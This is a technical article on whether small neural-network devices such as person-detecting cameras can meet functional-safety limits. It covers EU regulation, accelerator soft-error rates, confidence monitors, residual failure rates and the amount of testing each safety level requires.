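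DIN SPEC 92005, which the German standards institute DIN published in 2024, covers uncertainty quantification in machine learning. It defines common terms and gives requirements and recommendations for developing and using uncertainty methods. It can help a manufacturer explain to an assessor, for example, why it chose an ensemble over a single confidence score and how it tested that choice. A DIN SPEC is a voluntary document that a temporary group of organisations can write faster than a full standard. DIN SPEC 92005 contains no SIL or permitted error rate, so following it doesn't show that a device is safe enough.

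### What EU law requires

A manufacturer that sells machinery in the European Union must also comply with the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. The regulation treats software as a safety component if the manufacturer sells it separately and it performs a safety function.

Manufacturers can assess the compliance of most machines themselves. But the regulation requires an independent assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. This applies even if the manufacturer follows a standard.

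The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that continues to learn on the device clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the term covers one whose weights stay fixed after training. The distinction may make little practical difference for a camera that detects people, because devices that protect people by detecting their presence are on a second list. Manufacturers can assess devices on that list without an independent body only if they follow EU-recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Such standards hardly exist yet for person detection with neural networks. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a software company's introduction, notes that IEC 61508 isn't recognised in this way under any EU directive.

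Control systems must be designed so that a hardware or software fault doesn't create a dangerous situation. For self-evolving systems that work with some autonomy, the regulation also requires the machine to stay within its defined task and space, and people to be able to correct it at all times. The system must also record data about its safety decisions and keep that data for a year.

Storing a record of every decision could be difficult for a small device. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second and stores one byte for each decision would fill the 2 MB flash of the larger microcontroller board in less than two and a half days, even if the program took up no space. The manufacturer would need to add external storage or agree with the assessor on a shorter record, such as changes in the output and flagged predictions.

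The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs an independent assessment. The duties for high-risk AI include those described for medical devices. The act also requires the system to cope with errors and faults, and names backup systems and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. If the system keeps learning after sale, the developer must prevent the system's biased outputs from distorting later training.

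Manufacturers of machinery should check whether the July 2026 amendment does more than delay the start date, because lawmakers also debated regulating AI in machines through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate or minimum accuracy for a neural network, so the manufacturer has to propose a figure. The SIL and PL limits are the obvious starting point.

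## Can a neural accelerator meet the limits for hardware failures?

A small accelerator can probably stay within the industrial limits for hardware failures if its memory has error correction, but the strictest automotive limit is harder to meet. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, assessed whether a commercial design meets such limits. The Ethos-U55 is a block of circuitry that speeds up neural networks. Chipmakers place it next to an ordinary microcontroller core in chips for wearables, security cameras and medical devices.

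The assessment uses the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which run from A to D, the strictest. Tyagi and colleagues put the limit for a whole chip at 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. For comparison, the upper limit for a complete safety function is 100 FIT at SIL 3 and 1,000 FIT at SIL 2.

### Two million bit flips per network

Tyagi and colleagues simulated the accelerator's circuit in enough detail to track every flip-flop (a one-bit storage element) in every clock cycle. In each run, they flipped one randomly chosen bit in one cycle, let the inference finish and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. They injected over 2 million faults for each of three networks: CifarNet with 1.1 million weights, ResNet-18 with 11.2 million, and the speech recogniser Wav2Letter with 23 million.

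In this study, a bit flip counted as a silent data corruption only if it changed the predicted class or made the speech recognition worse. A flip that changed only the softmax outputs didn't count, so the results don't fully cover a device that flags predictions by confidence score.

If a share p of n injected faults corrupts the result, the margin of error at 99% confidence is:

margin = 2.58 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

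With 2 million faults and p = 2%, the margin is 0.03 percentage points. About 17,000 faults would give a margin of at most 1 percentage point at any p. The margin accounts for the random choice of faults, but not for errors in the simulated circuit or the assumed radiation rate.

To get a failure rate, the share p has to be combined with the chance that a flip happens at all:

corruptions per inference = P · N · p

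N is the number of flip-flops times the number of clock cycles in an inference, and P is the chance that a particular flip-flop flips during one cycle. Tyagi and colleagues apply the formula to each block of the accelerator and add the results. They assume 50 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops on a 16-nanometre chip, which makes P about 1.7 × 10^-27 at 1 GHz. They give P as about 10^-18, but that is the chance per second rather than per cycle. A block with 10,000 flip-flops, 300,000 cycles and p = 2% would then corrupt one inference in 10^19.

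### From failures per hour to failures per inference

The accelerator is only part of the chip, so Tyagi and colleagues give it a share of the 10 FIT equal to its share of the chip's area. The smallest version, which does 32 multiplications per cycle, gets a share of 0.12:

10 FIT × 0.12 = 1.2 FIT = 1.2 × 10^-9 failures per hour

At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, the accelerator completes 12 million inferences an hour if it never pauses:

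1.2 × 10^-9 / 12,000,000 = 1.0 × 10^-16 failures per inference

The paper prints 0.12 FIT at the intermediate step, which would lead to 1.0 × 10^-17. Its final limit is 1.0 × 10^-16, so the calculation evidently used 1.2 FIT. The same slip affects the other three versions:

| Multiplications per cycle | Share of area | Limit in FIT, recalculated | Limit per inference, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
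| 32 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.0 × 10^-16 |
| 64 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.2 × 10^-16 |
| 128 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 1.4 × 10^-16 |
| 256 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 2.3 × 10^-16 |

Tyagi and colleagues conclude that all four versions meet ASIL B and C but not D. They give the corruption rate as below 10^-16 per inference in their introduction and as at or above that value in their results section, and only the latter is consistent with their conclusion.

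If the same area share applies to the 100 FIT limit, the smallest version has between 1.2 and 12 FIT of silent corruption. That is at most about 1% of the SIL 2 limit for a complete safety function and 12% of the SIL 3 limit. A robot controller could therefore tolerate this rate even though the accelerator does not meet ASIL D. A heart monitor that classifies 70 beats a minute would run 4,200 inferences an hour, so its silent corruption rate would be thousands of times lower.

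### Protecting the most sensitive blocks

The most sensitive block was the traversal unit, which controls the order in which data pass through the multipliers. An error there can send many values to the wrong place. The weight decoder, which reads the weights and passes them to the multipliers, also needed strong protection in every version.

A block's size did not reliably predict its sensitivity. The activation unit has almost the same area as the traversal unit but causes far fewer corruptions, because the activation function or the rest of the network often cancels the error. The block that moves data to and from external memory is twice as large as the weight decoder but about equally sensitive, since it is often idle. The sensitivity ranking also changed with the network, so a developer who tests only one network may protect the wrong blocks.

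Tyagi and colleagues compared duplication with hardened flip-flops, which resist bit flips but take up more area:

- Duplicating nearly every block met ASIL D, at roughly twice the original area. The circuit that compares the two copies adds another 7 to 14% on a 16-nanometre chip.
- Hardening every block added around 60% and came very close to the limit without reaching it.
- A mixture met the limit with less area. In the smaller versions, it duplicated the traversal unit and weight decoder and hardened flip-flops elsewhere.

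The extra area for the mixture is 38% in the abstract, but 53% in the detailed results for Wav2Letter on a 16-nanometre chip. The first 15% of extra area cut the corruption rate to about 3 × 10^-16, so most of the extra area goes into the last threefold reduction. The largest version needed duplication in five of its six blocks.

### Is the ASIL D verdict too harsh?

The area rule makes the limit depend on what else is on the chip. Tyagi and colleagues based the shares on a Tesla chip for self-driving cars, and 12% seems a lot for a block that does 32 multiplications per cycle. If the figure of 0.12 were a percentage rather than a fraction, the limit would be 0.012 FIT. The same accelerator, with the same danger from a wrong prediction, would have a limit of 5 FIT on a small microcontroller chip where it took up half the area.

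The assumed inference time of 0.3 milliseconds is also doubtful. Tyagi and colleagues describe it as long enough for their slowest network, but using each of Wav2Letter's 23 million weights once takes 0.72 milliseconds at 32 multiplications per cycle and 1 GHz, and a convolutional network uses most weights many times. A longer inference allows more time for a bit flip, but it also raises the permitted rate per inference. If the simulated rates cover the whole inference while the limit assumes 0.3 milliseconds, the comparison is too strict.

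A rough estimate supports the same conclusion. At 50 FIT per megabyte, the accelerator would need about 200,000 flip-flops to reach the limit of 1.2 FIT if every bit flip changed a prediction, or 10 million if only 2% did. This doesn't prove that the accelerator meets ASIL D, because the paper gives no flip-flop count and brief glitches in the logic between flip-flops would add to the rate.

Other assumptions make the result too favourable. The assumed flip rate includes only flips caused by alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip and its packaging, not those caused by neutrons from cosmic rays. The calculation also omits memory errors and crashes.

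### What neutron beams show about memory

Tyagi and colleagues assume that parity bits or error-correcting codes protect the memory. Neutron tests show how much depends on this. At facilities such as ChipIR in the United Kingdom, engineers place a running chip in a beam about a billion times as intense as the natural neutron flux at sea level, which is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. They then scale the error count back:

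FIT = errors / (neutrons per cm² in the test) × 13 × 10^9

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the neutron beam must be weak enough that two hits in the same run are unlikely, because double hits almost never happen in normal use. Its tests stayed below one error per 1,000 runs.

*Trikarenos* (2024) reports such a test of a fault-tolerant 28-nanometre chip with 312 KB of protected memory. After 6.88 × 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre, the chip had detected and corrected 18,786 memory errors, all of them single-bit flips. The formula converts this to 355 FIT, or about 1,200 FIT per megabyte. Without error correction, the bit-flip rate of one megabyte would be about 1,000 times the 1.2 FIT limit. Many of these flips would be harmless, but they could still easily cause more failures than faults in the flip-flops. The heart monitor's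 6,000 weights take up so little memory that their bit-flip rate would be only about 7 FIT.

Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator, has no error correction in its buffers or multiplier array. *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators* (Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues, 2024) tested it with networks that control simulated walking robots. The worst case was 176 FIT, with 114 from silent corruptions and 62 from crashes. This is almost 18 times the ASIL D limit and above the SIL 3 limit, but only 18% of the SIL 2 limit.

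The robots often failed to recover from a wrong output, although their controllers received new position and speed data at every step. Two of the four robots fell in more than 80% of the runs with silent corruption. A robot arm does not have to balance, but the result is a reason not to assume that the next correct output will undo the damage.

Crashes made up about a third of the errors in the worst case, so leaving them out can greatly understate the failure rate. Tyagi and colleagues omit them because they are easier to detect. That is reasonable for a robot arm if a separate watchdog timer detects that the chip has stopped responding and stops the arm in time. It is less reasonable for a patient monitor, which can't protect the patient while it restarts.

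### How well does simulation predict beam results?

Simulation shows where an error starts and how it spreads. A beam test reveals little about this, but it hits the whole chip, including parts the simulation leaves out. *Demystifying Soft Error Assessment Strategies on ARM CPUs* (Chatzidimitriou, Bodmann and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on an ordinary Arm processor, using 13 programs and more than 80,000 simulated faults. For most programs, simulation predicted silent corruptions and application crashes accurately. It greatly underestimated crashes of the whole system because the simulator couldn't model proprietary parts of the hardware.

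This supports the use of simulation for silent errors, but it doesn't validate the Ethos-U55 figures. The Edge TPU's much higher rate doesn't refute them either, because the Edge TPU is a different accelerator with unprotected memory, and the beam test counted every changed output. Simulations can also give different results. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which accuracy dropped sharply once one bit in 10 million was wrong, and another in which it started to drop only when more than one in 100,000 was wrong. The paper attributes the difference mainly to quantization.

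Whether an accelerator meets the limits depends just as much on what counts as an error. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) classifies 96% of the silent errors on the GAP8 edge processor as tolerable. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) also found in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* that most silent errors left the predicted class unchanged and typically shifted its probability by 1.4 to 4.1%, depending on the network.

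### Newer accelerators

A recent proton test shows that one fault can affect many predictions. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues repeatedly ran ten pictures through an unprotected accelerator on a reprogrammable chip (*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, 2026). In one case, the accelerator gave 39 inputs in a row the same class, which was wrong for all ten pictures. It kept running at its normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual.

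At 10 pictures a second, 39 wrong results in a row would last almost four seconds. If each result were "no person", even a robot that waits for 20 such results before restarting would start moving. A limit per inference is a poor measure of this danger because it doesn't distinguish single errors from long runs.

Newer designs can detect errors with much less extra area. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) describes an accelerator whose checks caught more than 98% of errors in simulation. In a version with 128 × 128 multipliers, the checks added 1.3 to 1.8% to the area and about 3% to the power. In other configurations, the extra area reached 17%, so the checks may take up a larger share of a small edge accelerator. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for satellites, has a redundancy mode that corrected every error it detected in a simulation with 100,000 faults.

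Better tools should also make such assessments easier to repeat. *ENFOR-SA* (2026) simulates only the affected part of the accelerator in detail and runs the rest of the network as ordinary software. This is on average 569 times as fast as simulating the whole chip and 6% slower than a purely software-based test.

### An earlier safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a prototype around limits on activation ranges. They express the chance of a harmful result as:

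P(loss) = P(fault) · [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

If detection and mitigation each work 99% of the time, about 2% of faults still lead to a loss. The formula is an approximation for rates close to 1. If both rates were 0, it would give twice as many losses as faults.

The argument has three parts:

1. **Detection:** Geissler and colleagues injected single bit flips into three image classifiers. The range limits caught about 99% or more of the flips that silently changed a correct prediction.
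2. **Mitigation:** Replacing each out-of-range value with 0 cut silent corruptions by a factor of more than 38.
3. **Severity:** In a test with traffic cameras, they treated an error as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example by labelling a pedestrian as background. The limits reduced critical errors about as much as the others.

The safety case is based on an assumed bit-flip rate, so it isn't enough alone to show that a device meets a FIT limit. If a device has 1,000 FIT of bit flips in memory and 2% of them change a prediction, it has 20 FIT of silent corruption. A 38-fold reduction would leave about 0.5 FIT.

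However, this reduction applies to 32-bit floating-point networks. Range limits are ineffective in 8-bit networks, so a developer could reuse the structure of the argument there but would need a different detector, such as checksums, and new fault-injection results.

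## Can a confidence monitor bring prediction errors under the limits?

Prediction errors are far more frequent than the hardware failures of a small accelerator. A good confidence monitor could bring a person-detecting camera to about the limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. But the camera falls well short of SIL 1 if the monitor cannot detect even a few per cent of the network's misses. Showing by testing that the camera meets SIL 1 would take about three million entries into the danger zone without a failure.

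### The residual failure rate

The camera above the robot arm fails dangerously when someone enters the danger zone, the network misses the person, and the monitor raises no flag. The rate of such failures is:

dangerous failures per hour = D · m · u

D is the number of entries per hour, m is the probability that the network misses a person who enters, and u is the share of those misses that the monitor does not flag. Safety engineers call each entry a demand, because the safety function has to act. With 10 entries an hour, a miss probability of 1 in 10,000 and a monitor that flags 99% of the misses, the result is:

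10 × 10^-4 × 0.01 = 10^-5 per hour

At 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, the camera would fail dangerously about once in 11 years of continuous operation. SIL 1 requires a rate below 10^-5 per hour, so the camera narrowly fails to qualify. Without the monitor, the rate would be 10^-3 per hour, or one failure every six weeks. The monitor would have to flag more than 99.9% of the misses for SIL 2, and more than 99.99% for SIL 3.

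Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if every flag stops the arm in time, and they exclude hardware failures, which count toward the same limit.

A developer can also start from the limit and calculate how reliable the sensor must be. For SIL 1 and 10 entries an hour, the condition that Morikawa and Matsubara take from IEC TS 62998-1 limits the probability of failure per demand to one in a million. A sensor in the specification's performance class C may fail about three times in a million demands, or three times the limit. The developer therefore has to know how often people enter before choosing a performance class.

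### Counting entries instead of pictures

A camera that takes 10 pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, but only 10 people enter per hour. If each person takes two seconds to reach the arm, the camera has 20 pictures in which to detect them. Suppose the network misses a person in 10% of pictures and a single detection stops the arm. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing someone in all 20 pictures is 10^-20. If the network instead misses the same 10% of people in every picture, perhaps because their clothing blends into the floor, the probability is 10%. The error rate per picture is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it how safe the camera is.

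*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets a limit for a network that has to detect a sign while an aircraft taxis. The probability of failing to confirm the sign must be below 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation. The paper then relates this limit to the miss probability for a single image.

Suppose the system confirms a sign only if the network recognises it in at least 5 of 10 images, and the network misses it in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm the sign with a probability of 1.5 × 10^-4, just within the limit. If the network instead recognises the sign in either all ten images or none, the probability is 10%, 500 times the limit.

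Counting pictures also makes a test look larger than it is. The camera would take three million pictures in 83 hours, but only about 830 people would enter in that time.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) trained groups of four networks to locate cars in LiDAR data from two collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. The system rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Patel and Jung chose each threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit under another, such as rain.

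Patel and Jung got a clear yes or no from 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted each frame (one LiDAR scan) as an independent test, but from only 5 when they counted each recording as one test. A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds, and its labelled frames are half a second apart, so neighbouring frames show almost the same cars from almost the same place. Patel and Jung regard the count by recording as the valid one unless a developer can show that the frames are independent.

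For the robot arm, one entry is a sensible unit, but only if the entries vary enough, because 50 entries by the same worker in the same clothes are not 50 independent tests. An entry should count as a success only if the detection or flag comes early enough for the arm to stop.

### When the network and monitor fail together

The 99% in the calculation is the share of the network's actual misses that the monitor flags in use. A laboratory test can easily give a different figure. For example, a developer may measure the share of artificially blurred pictures that the monitor flags, although most misses in the factory have other causes.

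The network and the monitor may also have the same blind spots. Suppose a film of oil on the lens makes people fade into the background. The network reports an empty floor with high confidence, and the monitor accepts the result. If b is the share of misses to which the monitor is blind, and it flags 99% of the others, the unflagged share is:

u = b + (1 − b) · 0.01

The table uses the same 10 entries an hour and miss probability of 1 in 10,000.

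| Misses to which the monitor is blind | Misses flagged overall | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 11 years |
| 1% | 98% | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 5.7 years |
| 5% | 94% | 6.0 × 10^-5 | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 89% | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 1.0 year |

If the monitor fails on the same inputs as the network in 10% of the network's misses, dangerous failures become about 11 times as frequent. Improving the monitor on the other 90% hardly helps, because even if it flagged all of them, the rate of dangerous failures would still be 10^-4 per hour.

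Engineers commonly assume that in conventional hardware, 10% of failures in one channel also affect the other. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a Siemens example of an emergency stop that reaches SIL 3 under this assumption. It does so because the parts rarely fail, with the whole detection stage having between 10^-10 and 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour. The network in the camera misses someone a million or more times as often, so the same 10% would keep the system from reaching SIL 3.

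10% may be too low for a confidence monitor. In the wrist-sensor test described earlier, the monitor failed to flag at least four fifths of the neural network's misses when the sensor shifted. If the camera's monitor did no better, the camera would have 8 × 10^-4 dangerous failures per hour, almost as many as without a monitor. Published measurements of how often networks and monitors fail together are scarce, so a developer has to measure this for each product.

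#### Using a different kind of channel

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, consider a similar problem for driverless freight trains. From the available performance data, they conclude that a single channel based on a neural network can't meet the hazard rate required for SIL 3. They propose adding a channel that uses conventional image processing and treating the track as blocked if either channel reports an obstacle.

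This design depends on the two channels failing independently. If they do, two channels on the robot arm that each miss 1 person in 10,000 would together miss 1 in 100 million, which is right at the SIL 3 limit with 10 entries an hour. If 1% of one channel's misses had a cause that also made the other channel miss, together they would miss about 1 in a million, which is only at the SIL 1 limit.

Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using at least three networks that differ in their inputs or in their design, training data and development team. This approach scores worst for cost and difficulty in their rough comparison of five. The networks would also be hard to fit on a small microcontroller. A laser scanner or a pressure mat is a more practical second channel for the robot arm, because neither depends on how a person looks to a camera.

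### How much testing a claim needs

If an unflagged miss has probability p at each entry, the probability of n independent entries without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the number of entries that supports a claim with 95% confidence, the developer sets this to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n entries without a failure, the developer can therefore claim that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the camera with 10 entries an hour.

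| Level | Highest failure probability per entry | Entries without a failure | Test time at 10 entries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3,400 years |

A single failure raises the number for SIL 1 from 3 million to about 4.7 million. Even if the system in the motor-line test detected all 20 to 25 approaches, the rule would support only the claim that its miss probability is below about 12 to 15%.

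A hundred cameras would finish the SIL 1 test in about four months. But they would have to be in places with different people, lighting and clothing, because cameras above similar workplaces may all repeat the same successes.

Testing the network and the monitor separately doesn't shorten the test. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the network's errors, the developer needs about 300 errors, and the monitor must flag all of them. If the network misses 1 person in 10,000, collecting 300 errors takes about 3 million entries. The developer could provoke errors with fog machines or edited pictures, but those errors may be easier for the monitor to detect than the ones that occur in the factory.

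#### The hours for SIL 1

The rule also applies to hours of operation. The required number of failure-free hours is three divided by the PFH limit, provided that people enter as often during the test as in later use. An hour in which nobody enters does not test whether the camera would detect a person.

The upper limit for SIL 4 is 10^-8, which gives 300 million hours, the same figure Braband and Schäbe state. The upper limit for SIL 1 is 10^-5, which gives 300,000 hours, but they state 3 million. Their two figures differ by a factor of 100, although the limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

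Three million hours would fit the stricter end of the SIL 1 range, which is also the upper limit for SIL 2. The figure could be a mistake or a deliberate safety margin. A thousand devices would need four months to accumulate three million hours, compared with less than two weeks for the lower figure.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

The residual failure rate doesn't show how often the monitor stops the arm needlessly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures, each averaged over the test inputs:

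Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

Residual Hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor

Availability Cost = work done without the monitor − work done with it

The developer has to define "safety" and "work" for the application. In the simplest version, an unflagged error loses one unit of safety and a flag on a correct prediction loses one unit of work. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions with 50 errors, the monitor flagged 100 predictions and caught 35 of the errors. Its Safety Gain is 0.035, its Residual Hazard 0.015 and its Availability Cost 0.065. If the test inputs are entries into the danger zone, the Residual Hazard equals m · u, and multiplying it by D gives the dangerous failures per hour.

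The Availability Cost also shows when a monitor catches errors by luck. A monitor that flagged one picture in five at random would raise at least one flag over the 20 pictures of an entry 99% of the time. It would seem to catch 99% of the misses, but it would also stop the arm every few pictures when nobody was there.

#### Detecting errors and preventing accidents

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its network detected the person in its path. The monitor stopped the car when the picture had too little contrast or when detections changed implausibly from one frame to the next. The simulations included 12 kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, rain and sun flare, most at several strengths. The table shows the results of 53 runs, scored in two ways.

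| What the score counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the first row, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little loss. In the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and lost 80% of the driving time. A flag ended the run, so one false alarm near the start could remove all the frames that followed. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so with a real car the monitor would probably have prevented even fewer accidents.

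The accident scores are based on few events. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs (roughly eight) would have ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented about four of these. The test clearly shows that single-frame scores can be misleading, but it can't precisely estimate how much safety the monitor adds.

A flag can even make a system less safe. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor checked each candidate site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by whether it rejected unsafe sites, but only about a third when judged by where the drone actually landed. When the monitor rejected every site, the drone opened a parachute where it was, which could be more dangerous than landing at a site the monitor had wrongly rejected.

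Guerin and colleagues stress that these scores apply only to the tested network and application, so a manufacturer can't reuse a monitor's score after retraining the network or moving the camera to a different machine.

### Guarantees for a monitored network

Several methods put a statistical limit on the errors that remain after flagging. Like conformal prediction, they depend on test data that resemble the data in use.

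#### Thresholds under new conditions

In Patel and Jung's LiDAR tests, a threshold chosen in one condition often worked poorly in another. With a threshold chosen in clear weather, an average of 9% of the accepted detections per frame were wrong in clear weather, compared with 17% in rain. Checking only the AUROC would not have revealed this problem, because it was slightly higher in rain (0.856) than in clear weather (0.844). The uncertainty estimate still ranked detections well in rain, but there were more wrong detections, and they were spread differently over the frames. These figures treat frames as independent, so they are weaker evidence than they appear.

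Some thresholds kept wrong detections below 1% under the new condition, but with them the monitor accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. This could be dangerous with a robot arm, because the arm keeps moving if the system discards a doubtful detection of a real person. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit, on missed objects. It would be safer for the arm to treat a doubtful detection as a person.

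There were too few recordings available to support a strict claim that wrong detections stay below 1%. Patel and Jung need at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, with no wrong detections accepted in any of them. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings.

#### Accepting only well-tested regions

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) proposes a monitor that compares each input with earlier examples. The developer groups the network's features for these examples into boxes, some for examples the network classified correctly and others for its errors. The device accepts a prediction if the input's features fall into a "correct" box and rejects it if they fall into an "error" box.

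The aim is a guarantee of this form:

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%. One part of the guarantee covers errors inside each box, and the other covers how reliably the monitor detects whether a new input belongs in the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two parts to future work, so the method doesn't yet give an overall failure rate.

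The amount of data needed is also a problem. They suggest Hoeffding's inequality as one tool, which bounds how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. At 95% confidence, it needs about 15,000 examples in each box for a margin of 1 percentage point, and about 1.5 trillion for a margin of one in a million. The rule of three needs far fewer examples, but it applies only if none of them is an error.

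Bensalem and colleagues equate the network's overall error rate with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. That is too simple for the robot arm, because mistaking a pallet for a person counts as an error but only causes a needless stop. If the network's failures may coincide with failures elsewhere in the system, they recommend a guarantee for each input instead of an average for the whole network.

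#### Separate estimates for each situation

An average can hide the conditions in which most failures occur. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides a device's working conditions into situations, such as a clear day or a rainy night, and estimates performance separately for each. The paper tests the method on a detector for street scenes. The table shows how many of the labelled people the detector found.

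| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The average is close to the rate on a clear day and doesn't show the rate in fog. The estimate for fog is uncertain because it comes from only 22 people. The method starts each situation with two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, so the estimate is 6/24, or 25%, instead of 5/22, or 23%. It also reports the imaginary observations' share of the total as a measure of uncertainty, which is 2/24 in fog and almost zero on a clear day.

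When the situation is uncertain, the device can divide an observation between the possible situations. If there is an 80% probability that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Mistakes in recognising the situation can still distort the results. When Herd and colleagues assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

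The same division works for the residual failure rate. Suppose 1% of entries happen in fog:

| Condition | Share of entries | Network misses | Misses not flagged | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 2.5 × 10^-6 |
| Fog | 1% | 1 in 200 | 20% | 1.0 × 10^-4 |

The network still misses about 1 person in 10,000 on average. The camera would meet the SIL 1 limit in a test in clear conditions, but in use its rate of dangerous failures would be about ten times that limit, and 98% of those failures would happen in fog. The obvious remedy is to stop or slow the arm when a separate sensor detects fog.

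Herd and colleagues want to update the estimates with results from devices in use, for example by running a network in the background without letting it control anything. This requires true labels, which a laser scanner could provide on a factory floor.

### What engineers say about specifying monitors

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people from five companies and research projects for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. The interviewees' fields included driver assistance, telecommunications, industrial cameras and small networked devices. The study identified 17 problems in six groups.

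Five of the interviewees had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. The meaning of a confidence score was especially unclear. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence scores to measured performance before using them in a monitor. Calibration tests and error counts can show how the two are related.

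Four interviewees could see only the network's inputs and outputs, sometimes because a supplier refused to disclose how its network worked. A developer in that position can't use monitors that examine a network's features, and can't easily find out whether a monitor has the same blind spots as the network.

One interviewee said that a monitor in a car must use very little memory and computation, and might even need its own device. The same person noted that a second opinion lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. If the machine continues when nothing is reported, missing those objects is a safety problem as well as a loss of performance.

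Another interviewee objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the network to the monitor. Heyn and colleagues agree and recommend dividing the safety requirements between the network and the monitor, which could allow a simpler monitor. Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and most of the examples come from the car industry. But memory and computing time are at least as limited on a microcontroller.

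### Does a confidence monitor count as a diagnostic?

There are reasonable arguments for and against counting a confidence monitor as a diagnostic under IEC 61508. If it counted, a manufacturer could treat the misses it flags as detected failures and use the share of misses it flags as diagnostic coverage.

The argument in favour is that the monitor, like a memory test, detects a dangerous condition and stops the machine before anyone gets hurt. Braband and Schäbe's proposal to treat prediction errors as random failures also supports this. Once the errors have a failure rate, the share that the monitor flags reduces the dangerous part of that rate as diagnostic coverage would. Morikawa and Matsubara allow a monitor to carry the full SIL, but only after an analysis has found and removed the causes that could disable both the network and the monitor.

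The argument against is that the standard's definition concerns hardware failures. A memory test compares the hardware with a known correct state, while a confidence monitor has no correct answer to compare with. Engineers can list the faults a memory test detects, but the share a confidence monitor flags changes with the weather, the workers and the training data. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said they have no models of how networks fail, so they can't list the errors a monitor should catch.

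Counting the monitor as a diagnostic can also produce absurd results. The chip in the earlier example had 500 FIT of safe failures, 450 FIT of detected dangerous failures and 50 FIT of undetected ones. The camera's network misses one person per 1,000 hours, or 1 million FIT. If the monitor flags 99% of these misses, the safe failure fraction (SFF) becomes:

SFF = (500 + 450 + 990,000) / 1,001,000 ≈ 99%

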